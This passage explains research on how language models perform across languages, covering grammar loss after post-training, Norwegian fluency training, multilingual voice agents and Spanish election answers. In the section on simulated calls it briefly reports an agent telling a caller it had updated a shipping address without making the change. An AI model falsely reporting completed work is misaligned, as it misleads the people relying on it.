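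Asking a model directly which sentence is correct gives much lower scores than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the same pairs. To answer, the model has to follow an English instruction, compare two nearly identical sentences and keep track of which was which. It also predicts the next token after the question rather than calculating the two probabilities and reporting the higher one, and nothing in pretraining forces that token to match those probabilities. A model can therefore favour "the boy walks" whenever it writes and still answer that "the boy walk" is correct.

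Chen and Jumelet call the difference between a post-trained model's scores on plain probability and on the direct question the "inarticulate gap". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 79.2% on the first and 57.3% on the second, a gap of 22 points. Its gap was 23 points in the seven languages with the most text, so the cause isn't a lack of grammatical knowledge. The gap was 12 points in the languages with the least text, because the model's plain probability score was already close to chance. Languages with a large gap in the base model also tended to have one after post-training (rank correlation 0.60), which suggests that the problem starts in pretraining.

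Larger models answer the question better. In those seven languages, the gap of the post-trained Gemma 3 models fell from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 at 27 billion. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did better on the question (82.3%) than on plain probability (76.1%). Small models can struggle with such questions even in English. In *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a small Gemma 4 base model scored 78.3% with plain probability on pairs made of common words, but only 56.4% with a yes-or-no question. Yet this test is easier to pass than the one in M-GATE. White and Arase asked about each sentence separately and counted a pair as right if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence, so a model that says yes to nearly everything could still pass.

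The direct question therefore underestimates the grammatical ability of most models in the study, but not of the strongest one. Scores on the question reflect both grammar and skill at following instructions, in proportions that differ between models.

### How large the loss is

Chen and Jumelet call the fall in accuracy after post-training the "linguistic alignment tax". Alignment here means training a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In its raw form, the tax is the base model's accuracy minus the post-trained model's. A second version divides this by how far the base model was above chance:

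normalised tax = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50)

After assistant training, the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 99.2% to 96.2% in English and from 92.2% to 84.3% in Hebrew. The tax, which is the share of accuracy above the 50% chance level that was lost, is 3.0 / 49.2, or about 6%, in English and 7.9 / 42.2, or about 19%, in Hebrew. The Hebrew drop is about 2.6 times the English drop in percentage points, but the Hebrew tax is just over three times as large because Hebrew accuracy started closer to chance.

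The table gives the results for plain probability in the largest model of each family. The last column is the formula applied to the average scores.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Normalised tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 83.5 | 82.4 | 1.0 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 80.9 | 79.2 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 80.4 | 78.1 | 2.2 | 7% |
| TinyAya (3.35 billion) | 76.7 | 74.6 | 2.1 | 8% |
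| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 84.2 | 79.5 | 4.7 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 85.6 | 76.1 | 9.5 | 27% |

Gemma 4 was the best of the base models but the second-worst after post-training. The published normalised figures differ from these because Chen and Jumelet apply the formula to each language and then average the results. Their figure for Gemma 4 is 30.9%, and the lowest of the six is 1.4%, for TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere.

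TinyAya's figure depends heavily on one language, Bhojpuri. Of the 34 Bhojpuri pairs, the base model got 18 right and the post-trained model got 24. Guessing would get 17, so the formula gives (18 − 24) / (18 − 17), or −600%. Without Bhojpuri, TinyAya's average would be about 8%, the same as in the table. The comparison between Gemma 4 and the others is sound, but TinyAya is not the family that loses least.

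The loss also depends on how much text a language has. These are average accuracies on plain probability for the same six models:

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Normalised tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 million | 36, such as Wolof | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20, such as Welsh | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38, such as Dutch | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
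| over 100 billion | 7, such as English | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |

The languages with the least text have the highest normalised tax, but they lose the fewest points. Chen and Jumelet conclude that these languages are affected most, and a further analysis of theirs supports this conclusion. They compared pairs on which the base model had been equally confident, and in every family the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most.

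Larger models lose less in some families but not in others. In Gemma 3, the tax in the seven languages with the most text fell from 23.4% at 1 billion parameters to 7.1% at 27 billion, and in Llama the average loss fell from 4.7 points in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest. In Gemma 4 it stayed between 8.0 and 9.5 points at every size. Developers post-train mostly on data in high-resource languages, which may explain why models do worse in other languages. But none of the companies has published its full recipe, so outsiders can't say what Google did differently with Gemma 4.

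### Which sentences a model gets wrong afterwards

The net loss combines losses and gains. Gemma 4 got 14.5% of the pairs right as a base model but wrong after post-training, and 2.9% wrong as a base model but right afterwards. The other five families also lost more pairs than they gained.

The base model had been less sure about most of the lost pairs. In Gemma 4, the median difference in log-probability between the right and the wrong sentence was 5.0 for pairs it later lost and 8.0 for pairs it kept. Even a difference of 5.0 means that the base model gave the correct sentence about 150 times the probability of the wrong one.

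The losses were larger for rarer forms. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of the pairs with a dual (a form for exactly two) and 21.5% of those with a plural, compared with 11.7% of those in the third person. In English it lost 43 pairs, only six of which had an attractor between the subject and the verb. After post-training it preferred "Many details remains to be worked out" to the version with "remain", and "The points system act as a guide" to the one with "acts". Current assistants rarely make such mistakes when they write English, so the test may be measuring an effect of how it presents the sentences rather than the model's grammar.

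### Lost grammar or an unfamiliar format

Assistants receive their input inside a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that show where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text and the post-trained models the same sentences inside their own templates. Each model therefore received its usual format, but the comparison changed both the weights and the text around the sentence. An isolated newspaper sentence is unusual in a chat, and that alone could affect the probabilities.

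Running the post-trained models on plain text as well would separate the two effects. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how assistants refer to themselves, compares models with and without the template for this reason. Chen and Jumelet did not run this control, although they list the template as one possible explanation for the differences between families.

Their results suggest that format matters. On plain probability, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 seemed to improve with post-training, from 72.2% to 78.2%. But with the native cue, a single introductory line, the base model scored 81.9% and the post-trained one 79.8%. Post-trained models beat their base versions in four of the 23 sizes on plain probability and in none with the native cue.

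After post-training, Gemma 4's accuracy fell by 9.5 points on plain probability but by only 2.1 points, from 84.4% to 82.3%, on the direct question, which is a normal thing to ask in a chat. This is another sign that the model forgot less grammar than the larger fall suggests, since its answers should otherwise have become much worse too. However, post-training may also have made it better at answering questions, which would hide some of the loss.

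Other studies show how much format can distort results. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports that adding the chat template greatly changed the size of the probability margins in two Qwen 2.5 models, although base and post-trained models kept the same order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) in Greek, one model at first seemed to get worse because a software bug had put a stray marker in front of correct answers, which led the grading model to reject them. Fixing the bug turned the loss into a gain.

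There is also evidence that the loss is real. Jumelet and colleagues had earlier found almost the same fall for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from 90.2% to 85.8%. They tried several chat templates for the Gemma 3 assistants and saw no improvement, which suggests that they got their main scores without a template. A loss of a few points therefore probably doesn't come from the template. There is no such evidence for Gemma 4's much larger loss, and the template may account for a good part of it.

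### Why translated examples make a model less fluent

To isolate the effect of a post-training recipe, researchers need to apply different recipes to the same base model. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* for Norwegian Bokmål, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. They measured fluency, meaning whether a text is grammatical and natural enough to pass for a native speaker's.

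Post-training normally needs thousands of example conversations, and hardly any language besides English and Chinese has enough written by native speakers, so developers usually translate English examples by machine. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each translated answer token by token, so it learns the wording along with the content, including any English patterns left over from the translation.

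A Norwegian model trained this way wrote that the Eurovision Song Contest takes place *på en natt i mai*, copying the English "on one night in May". Norwegian needs no preposition there. The model also began an answer with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("Based on its origin"), which sounds unnatural in Norwegian.

The alternative is to train the model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and an LLM judge gave each a score from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, safety and suitable length. The training program then compared each score with the average for that prompt:

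advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose there were four answers, with scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.2, 0, 0 and 1.2. Training makes the answer that scored 8 more probable and the one that scored 4 less probable, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. The model never learns to imitate anyone else's wording, so if its Norwegian is fluent to begin with, it should stay fluent.

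### What Norwegian speakers preferred

Samuel and colleagues compared three models derived from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter multilingual model. Two started from a version further pretrained on Norwegian, then trained briefly on 1,000 English conversations to learn the chat format. One of these continued with supervised fine-tuning on machine-translated answers, and the other trained on its own outputs to the same prompts. The third was Mistral's official assistant, which also served as the judge during training.

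Five native speakers, all master's students in language technology or computer science, compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts. They chose the more fluent answer or called the two equal, regardless of whether the content was correct. A model earned a point when more of the students preferred its answer and half a point for a tie. The model trained on its own outputs won 67.5% of the points against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against Mistral's assistant. The model trained on translations won 87.5% against Mistral's assistant.

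In about a third of the comparisons, the students rated the two Norwegian models' answers as equally fluent. The 67.5% therefore means that the model trained on its own outputs won about half the comparisons outright and lost about one in six. Both models wrote very fluent Norwegian, and the difference came mostly from occasional traces of translation.

The winning model was far more fluent than its judge. To test whether the choice of judge mattered, the researchers trained a program to score fluency and repeated the model's training with eight different judges. The judges scored between 39.0 and 84.2 out of 100 for fluency in Norwegian, but every model trained with them scored between 92.1 and 94.2. A judge evidently doesn't need to write Norwegian well, though it does need to understand it.

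Using machine-translated Norwegian instead of English for just the 1,000 introductory conversations lowered the final score from 94.2 to 91.0, even though all later training used the model's own outputs. Translation quality mattered more in supervised fine-tuning, where models trained on text from the best translation system scored 85.7 and those trained on text from the smallest scored 68.2.

These scores are less reliable than the students' verdicts. The scoring program learned partly from sentences that the researchers had translated into English and back as examples of bad Norwegian, so it is especially sensitive to translation. But it agreed with the students in 85.5% of the cases where they had a clear preference.

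The study doesn't show whether the method also preserves grammatical agreement. The guidelines for the students listed agreement errors such as *en elsket medlem* ("a beloved member"), which has a masculine article with a neuter noun, but the students gave each answer a single overall verdict. Norwegian is also missing from MultiBLiMP, so nobody can compare the result directly with the losses that Chen and Jumelet found.

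Evidence from Swedish supports the finding on translated data. Samuel and colleagues cite Kunz (2026), who found that fine-tuning a model on machine-translated Swedish quickly made it less fluent. This finding doesn't test the other half of the Norwegian result, the benefit of training a model on its own outputs.

That benefit depends on a base model that already writes the language well, because the method can't add fluency that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers had built such a model for Norwegian by training it on a large amount of Norwegian text. For a language like Fijian, there may be too little text to build one.

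## Voice agents for customer service in five languages

Grammar tests usually judge written sentences one at a time, but many people now talk to a language model when they phone a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. A voice agent has to understand the caller, find the right account and change an order or booking, and it can fail at any of these tasks as well as make grammatical errors. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin.

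The researchers work for Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, for Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, and for Princeton University. Sierra and Mercor funded the study, which appeared in September 2026. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Sierra was not evaluating its own product. But Sierra offers voice agents in more than 70 languages, according to its *μ-Bench*, a test of speech transcription. It therefore benefits if companies believe that off-the-shelf models need expert work in each language. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the calls.

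### How a simulated call works

The method comes from an English test that Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) described in *τ-Voice*. One model, GPT-5.5, plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. It writes each line, and a speech program reads the line aloud. Another model, the agent, hears the audio and replies in speech. The two exchange sound in slices of a fifth of a second, so they can interrupt each other.

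When a call ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state and whether the agent took the required steps and gave the caller the necessary information. It then marks the call as a pass or a fail. In the English test, one agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address but never made the change, so the call failed. The program doesn't grade how well the agent speaks, so a call full of grammatical errors can still pass if the agent changes the right order.

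Native speakers adapted the callers to each language and reviewed sample calls. In Hindi, the customer Allison Reeves became Neha Gupta, with an Indian phone number. One Hindi caller talks fast and mixes in English, and another speaks Hindi that leans towards Urdu. Callers spell out names with phrases like "R for Rajdhani".

The test has 50 tasks each for retail, airlines and telecoms, all in six languages, for a total of 900. Five voice configurations attempted every task once, making 4,500 calls. The configurations were OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, each with little reasoning and with a lot, and xAI's Grok Voice.

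### Task completion compared with English

Agents completed about as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but far fewer in Korean and Mandarin. The table shows the difference from English in percentage points:

| Language | Task completion, GPT and Gemini only | Task completion, all five configurations | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | not significant | within 3.2 | −4.6 |
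| Portuguese | not significant | within 3.2 | −3.7 |
| Hindi | not significant | within 3.2 | −3.1 |
| Korean | −18.8 | −14.7 | −12.6 |
| Mandarin | −9.5 | −8.4 | −11.8 |

The losses in the paper's abstract, 14.7 points in Korean and 8.4 in Mandarin, are averages for all five configurations over the 4,500 calls. For the significance tests, the researchers ran the GPT and Gemini configurations a second time and left out Grok, which had only one run. The losses were then 18.8 points in Korean (95% confidence interval 14.8 to 23.3) and 9.5 in Mandarin (6.0 to 13.4). Including Grok lowers the average loss because its scores varied least between languages. Its best and worst languages differed by only 8.7 points, so it lost at most that much in Korean.

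The interaction score measures how smoothly a call goes. It falls when an agent replies late or not at all, talks over the caller, reacts to a cough or an "mm-hmm", speaks for more than 45 seconds without a break, or uses its tools wrongly. Agents failed to respond properly in 46.3% of Korean calls, compared with 27.8% of English calls. They talked over the caller in 90.9% of Mandarin calls, compared with 78.0% of English calls.

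Ray and colleagues also gave the same tasks to two strong text models, which exchanged written messages with the customer. In Korean, the text models completed 82.0% of the tasks and the voice agents 40.9%, the largest gap of any language. So a strong model can do most of the Korean tasks, including those with Korean names, when it reads them. But the text models were also different models and had no interruptions to deal with, so the gap doesn't show that hearing is the problem.

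### Names that the database doesn't find

Before an agent can change an order, it has to identify the caller, often by looking up a name. Korean and Chinese speakers put the family name first. The simulated callers did this correctly, but agents often entered the two parts in the English order. Here is how that goes wrong for an invented customer who introduces herself as Kim Minji:

| | First name | Last name | Result |
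|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's record | Minji | Kim | |
| Agent's search | Kim | Minji | no match |

If a voice agent can't find the caller's record, it has no account to work on, and every later step fails. GPT and Gemini found the exact record in 81–85% of calls in English, 60–74% in Mandarin and only 26–56% in Korean. Some Mandarin lookups failed even though the caller had correctly spelled the name in Latin letters. Callers also explained which Chinese characters their names contain, which doesn't help an agent that has to search in Latin script.

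*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that differences in naming customs, such as name order, make name-recognition software less reliable. Identifying callers is also hard in English. Ray and colleagues found that it was the main bottleneck because voice agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

The fall in successful lookups is large enough to account for the lost tasks, but evidence suggests that name order is only part of the cause. Some telecoms customers identified themselves by phone number instead of by name and date of birth. In Korean, agents completed 35.2% of the tasks when customers gave a phone number and 32.0% when they gave a name, so avoiding names hardly helped. In Mandarin, agents did worse with phone numbers (33.6% against 40.8%). The two groups of customers had different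 tasks, so this comparison is rough.

The researchers also reran 30 retail tasks with changed identities. Giving Mandarin-speaking callers the original English names left Gemini at 53.3% and lowered GPT from 36.7% to 20.0%. If Chinese names were the whole problem, English names should have helped, although an English name in a Mandarin sentence may be just as hard to catch. Storing the names in Chinese characters raised GPT to 53.3% and made no difference to Gemini. With 30 tasks, a change of 16.7 points is only five tasks. The researchers did not run this experiment in Korean.

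Mishearing probably contributes too. In μ-Bench, Sierra compared five transcription services on 250 real customer-service calls and found that accuracy could be five times worse in Mandarin than in English. The voice agents process speech directly instead of using these services, but they have to recognize the same sounds.

### Masculine forms in a female voice

All the agents had female voices, but the researchers accidentally left their gender out of the instructions. In Hindi, this matters in almost any offer of help, because the verb usually shows the speaker's gender. In Portuguese, a woman says *obrigada* for "thank you" and a man says *obrigado*.

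Hindi agents referred to themselves in the masculine in 49.5% of calls and used any feminine form in only 5.3%. *τ-Multilingual* reports overall failure rates for gender agreement of 27.2% in Hindi and 29.6% in Portuguese, which combine the agent's errors about its own gender, its errors about the caller's gender, and ordinary mismatches between words. The 27.2% and 49.5% figures for Hindi are consistent only if the check let many masculine self-references pass or if the rates have different denominators, and the paper doesn't explain which.

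Speech translation models also default to masculine forms. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that they need cues from the speaker's voice to produce feminine forms, while their masculine forms depend more on existing bias. A voice agent with no instruction about its gender has even less information for choosing between the two.

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent that it is a woman. When Ray and colleagues tried this in 30 calls per language, the failure rate fell from 30.7% to 20.0% in Portuguese but rose from 30.0% to 40.0% in Hindi. Each change amounts to about three calls and could easily be due to chance. The instruction did change the mix of errors. An agent that starts using feminine forms for itself may also use them for other people, as some models did in MORPHOGEN's written sentences, but Ray and colleagues don't break down the errors in enough detail to check this.

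More detailed instructions have worked better in written text. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, wrote separate guidance on gender for 42 languages and dialects and revised it after surveying ten native speakers of each. They had GPT-4o, now an old model, summarise invented meetings. With the guidance, the share of summaries that assumed a gender without evidence fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that got a known gender wrong fell from 26% to 14%. Errors about a known gender decreased in only about half the languages, and native speakers noticed slightly more of them in Spanish and Russian. The guidance didn't cover Hindi.

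### Task scores and gender errors

Agents' task scores held up in Hindi and Portuguese, even though more than a quarter of the gender checks failed. Scores fell most in Korean and Mandarin, where verbs and adjectives don't agree for gender, so grammatical gender doesn't explain which languages lost tasks in these calls. The two problems need separate fixes, because correcting verb endings wouldn't help an agent find a Korean caller's account, and reordering names wouldn't stop it from using the wrong gender in Hindi.

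The scoring partly explains this pattern. The program that checks the database can't detect a masculine ending, so a gender error could make a task fail only if it confused the simulated caller. A company that monitored only task completion would conclude that its Hindi agent was as good as its English one.

India is a major market for voice agents, according to *IndicFDB* (2026), a test of how well agents time their speech in ten languages spoken there. Errors that don't affect the task score could therefore reach many callers.

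### Guessing the caller's gender

Agents also have to choose grammatical forms that match the caller's gender. A polite Hindi agent says *āp kar saktī haĩ* ("you can do it") to a woman and *āp kar sakte haĩ* to a man, and a formal Portuguese one says *a senhora* or *o senhor*. An agent could use the caller's voice to choose, but Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, found that speech models often relied on the topic instead.

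They wrote first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral subjects, without any word that revealed the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read each one, which gave 180 recordings. Five models had to state the speaker's gender in one word. These are the percentages they got wrong:

| Model | Topic matches voice, all languages | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
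|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

GPT-4o-audio could evidently tell men's and women's voices apart, since it almost always identified the speaker's gender correctly when the topic matched the gender stereotype. But in English, it identified every man who talked about a topic like nurseries as a woman. A man who phones a shop about baby clothes might also be mistaken for a woman.

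The test probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers picked the most stereotyped passages, each percentage for a clash comes from about 20 recordings, and the OpenAI and Google models are older than those in *τ-Multilingual*. Agents also rarely have to state a caller's gender. Only 5% of the models' outputs contained a gendered pronoun when they reworded a passage, but 92% did when they had to summarise it in the third person, and the pronoun again tended to follow the topic. Companies that have a model write up each call for their records should therefore expect this error even in English.

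Guessing a caller's gender from their voice is not always right either. Scientific American's *Voice Training Is a Medical Necessity for Many Transgender People* describes how human customer-service staff decide within seconds, from cues such as pitch, whether to say "sir" or "ma'am", and how distressing a wrong guess is for many transgender callers. Liu and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that models avoid inferring gender unless asked to, and they don't recommend better gender recognition.

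### Polite and natural speech

Native speakers who reviewed the calls in *τ-Multilingual* also found wording that no human agent would use, as well as failures of politeness:

| Language | Unnatural wording | Politeness and address |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | the English term "user id" | none listed |
| Portuguese | *nenhum voo ainda foi voado* ("no flight has yet been flown") | mixed formal and informal address |
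| Hindi | none listed | left out *-ji*, a mark of respect after a name |
| Korean | read out names of software tools, such as "check_sim_status" | left out verb forms that honour the subject |
| Mandarin | the English phrase "toggle data" | unsuitable titles, missing particles at the ends of sentences |

Korean has no gender agreement, but its verbs must match the person they describe, which is a kind of agreement. "Went" is *gasseoyo* for most people but *gasyeosseoyo* for someone the speaker should honour, such as a customer.

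No system was best at everything. These are averages over the languages:

| System | Tasks completed | Unnatural utterances | Utterances with an audible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, little reasoning | 41% | 32% | 8% |
| GPT, much reasoning | 56% | 30% | 7% |
| Gemini, little reasoning | 36% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemini, much reasoning | 54% | 38% | 9% |
| Grok | 75% | 43% | 21% |

Grok completed the most tasks in every language but sounded the least natural, and its calls lasted almost 25 minutes on average, about twice as long as the other models' calls. In Hindi, GPT sounded more natural than the other models but, with little reasoning, made the most gender errors (49.3%). Its Mandarin lacked sentence-ending particles in 40–61% of cases, while the other models almost never left them out. A single quality score for each model would not show these weaknesses.

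### What an error costs when the task succeeds

An agent that addresses a woman as a man burdens her even if her refund goes through. Harvard Health's *Misgendering* notes that each time it happens, the person has to decide whether to correct the speaker or let it go. On a call, correcting the agent takes time and risks derailing a request that is nearly finished. An agent with a female voice that uses masculine forms for itself sounds odd and perhaps careless, but it doesn't misgender the caller. The failure rates in *τ-Multilingual* combine the two errors, so they don't show how many callers were addressed as the wrong gender.

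*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured the work of correcting gender in written translations. In the study, 88 people corrected Google's translations from English into Italian, Spanish and German, making the person described a woman in one version and a man in the other. Across the experiments, 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to correct for a woman and 1 hour 8 minutes for a man. The feminine versions also needed about three times as many edits per word (the paper's summary gives four). Women would face similar extra work if they had to correct a complaint or application that an agent had drafted for them. The finding doesn't apply directly to phone calls, because callers can't edit speech.

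### Simulated callers and real ones

The simulated customers read a transcript of the agent's words instead of hearing its voice. If an agent mispronounces a price, a simulated customer still gets the right number, while a real one might write down the wrong amount. Of 72,164 utterances, 1,094 contained an audible error in a number, date or currency. A simulated customer also has no reason to lose patience with an agent that gets its gender wrong.

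Reviewers checked 30 calls per language and blamed the simulated caller for only 5 of the 104 failures. This is good evidence that the callers rarely caused failures, but it doesn't show that they behaved like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do the same kind of retail and airline tasks in written English chats. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the chats with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers, who were politer and gave more details at once. People also judged that a third of the chats that passed the automatic database check had failed or only partly succeeded, and that 70.6% of the chats that failed it had succeeded. The check is therefore an imperfect measure even of whether customers got what they wanted.

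Simulated customers may also represent some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks in English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones, averaged over levels of difficulty, by 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 18.9 points both for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulated callers are similarly uneven across languages, they could account for part of the difference between Korean and English in *τ-Multilingual*. Checking this would require real Korean speakers to make the same calls.

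## Election answers in Spanish and what counts as fair treatment

Ray and colleagues used simulated callers, so failed calls harmed nobody. A voter who gets a wrong or incomplete answer from a chatbot may lose the chance to vote. US voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and they change from one election to the next. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested whether chatbots answer voters' questions as well in Spanish as in English. They did the work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation.

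### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen were ordinary, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five were leading questions that assumed something false or misleading, for example about voting machines. In June 2026, they asked six models each question in both languages, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models were the free defaults, with web search turned on.

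They first compiled a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with these references and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts gave each answer one of four codes:

- Accurate and complete: the answer is current and contains what the question calls for.
- Incomplete or unclear: the core is right, but a voter who followed the answer could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.
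- Outdated: the answer presents dates or rules from an earlier election as current.
- Inaccurate: the answer contradicts the reference or invents something, such as a deadline or a required document.

### What Spanish speakers got

These are the results for the ordinary questions, in per cent of about 900 answers per language:

| Code | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71 | 55 |
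| Incomplete or unclear | 16 | about 27 |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12 | 18 |

This decline is 16 percentage points, or about 23% of the English score, although the report's summary calls it 16%. Missing details account for roughly ten of the 16 points, and outdated or false information for the other six. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so shorter answers don't explain the gap. Literal translation made some answers unclear, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. The question about voting by mail had one of the largest gaps, with 77% of answers complete in English and 42% in Spanish.

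Two of the errors could lead people to lose their vote. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file has a few days to confirm it. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, but for 2026 it is five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who relied on the answer could have tried to confirm the signature on 10 November, two days too late. In Minnesota, the models often listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as possible witnesses for an absentee ballot. A voter who knew neither might give up, although any adult US citizen has been allowed to be a witness since 2024. For each question, seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. Only six of the 12 were in Spanish, so both languages had errors.

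All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. Some of the Spanish scores below come from subtracting the published loss from the English score:

| Model | English | Spanish | Points lost | Spanish as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 7 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 | over 20 | 71–76% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 10 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 14 | 78% |
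| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 | 23 | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 23 | 62% |

The overall gap is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models could be. GPT-5.5's loss is 11 answers out of 150, and the researchers asked each question only once. They collected Meta's answers by hand, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

The gap almost vanished on the leading questions, where the models rejected the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think models handle such claims well because journalists have covered and debunked them so often. The Spanish answers still gave voters less to check. One in six cited no source and 69% directed the user to a reliable one, compared with about 3% and 81% in English.

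### Why Spanish answers leave things out

In an interview that ISD summarises on its website, de la Fuente suggested that models are less precise in Spanish because they have fewer sources. This explanation only partly fits the data, because each model cited a similar mix of sources in both languages. Models may also be less precise in Spanish because they sometimes answer without searching. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

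The report argues that models have the knowledge but leave things out in Spanish, so the gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve. The scores are mixed evidence for this. The best model lost the fewest points, which suggests that better models may close the gap, but Gemini, the second-best in English, lost more than 20. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model versions on 11 multilingual datasets and also found that higher overall performance didn't necessarily come with greater fairness across languages.

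The figures don't describe the typical US voter's experience. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes, where models are most likely to be out of date. They also reached five of the six models through the developer interface, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. ChatGPT probably improved before the election, since an October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that official voting information was live in ChatGPT "across languages". But on the eve of the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

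The gap also appeared in 2024, when Proof News and Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking outlet, tested five models. According to the Latin Times, more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. Those shares are far higher than in 2026, but the questions and scoring were different.

### When a gap is a harm

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies a free toolkit for measuring unfairness in AI, defines unfairness by its effect on people, whatever the cause or intention. It distinguishes several kinds of harm, including allocation harms, in which a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring or lending, and quality-of-service harms, in which a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper*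 (2020) lists demeaning treatment separately as a denigration harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found broad agreement on allocation, quality-of-service and representational harms.

People can suffer one kind of harm without the others. A Spanish speaker who gets a vaguer answer than an English speaker suffers a quality-of-service harm, as does a Khmer speaker who pays for more tokens to ask the same question. If a bank's model rejects a loan application because it misreads the applicant's Spanish, the applicant loses a benefit. A voice agent that misgenders a caller demeans her without denying her anything.

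A poor election answer can be hard to classify as either worse service or a lost benefit. Although the chatbot doesn't decide whether a ballot counts, Fairlearn includes information among the things a system can withhold. An answer that omits the option of a provisional ballot, which officials count after checking that the voter is eligible, withholds information the voter needs.

Some people would say that a worse answer in Spanish isn't unfair, because companies have less Spanish material to work with and a partial answer is better than none. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) describes a related view, that a model may be less accurate in languages with less training data but must not penalise a language for its structure.

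That is a reasonable defence for Fijian but a weak one for Spanish, which has plenty of text online. On exam questions, Anthropic's current models do almost as well in Spanish as in English, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 78% of its English score on the election questions. The models also often gave the missing details when the question was in English. A partial answer is better than none only if the voter knows it is partial, because someone who would otherwise have read an official page in Spanish may end up worse off.

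### Three yardsticks for the same scores

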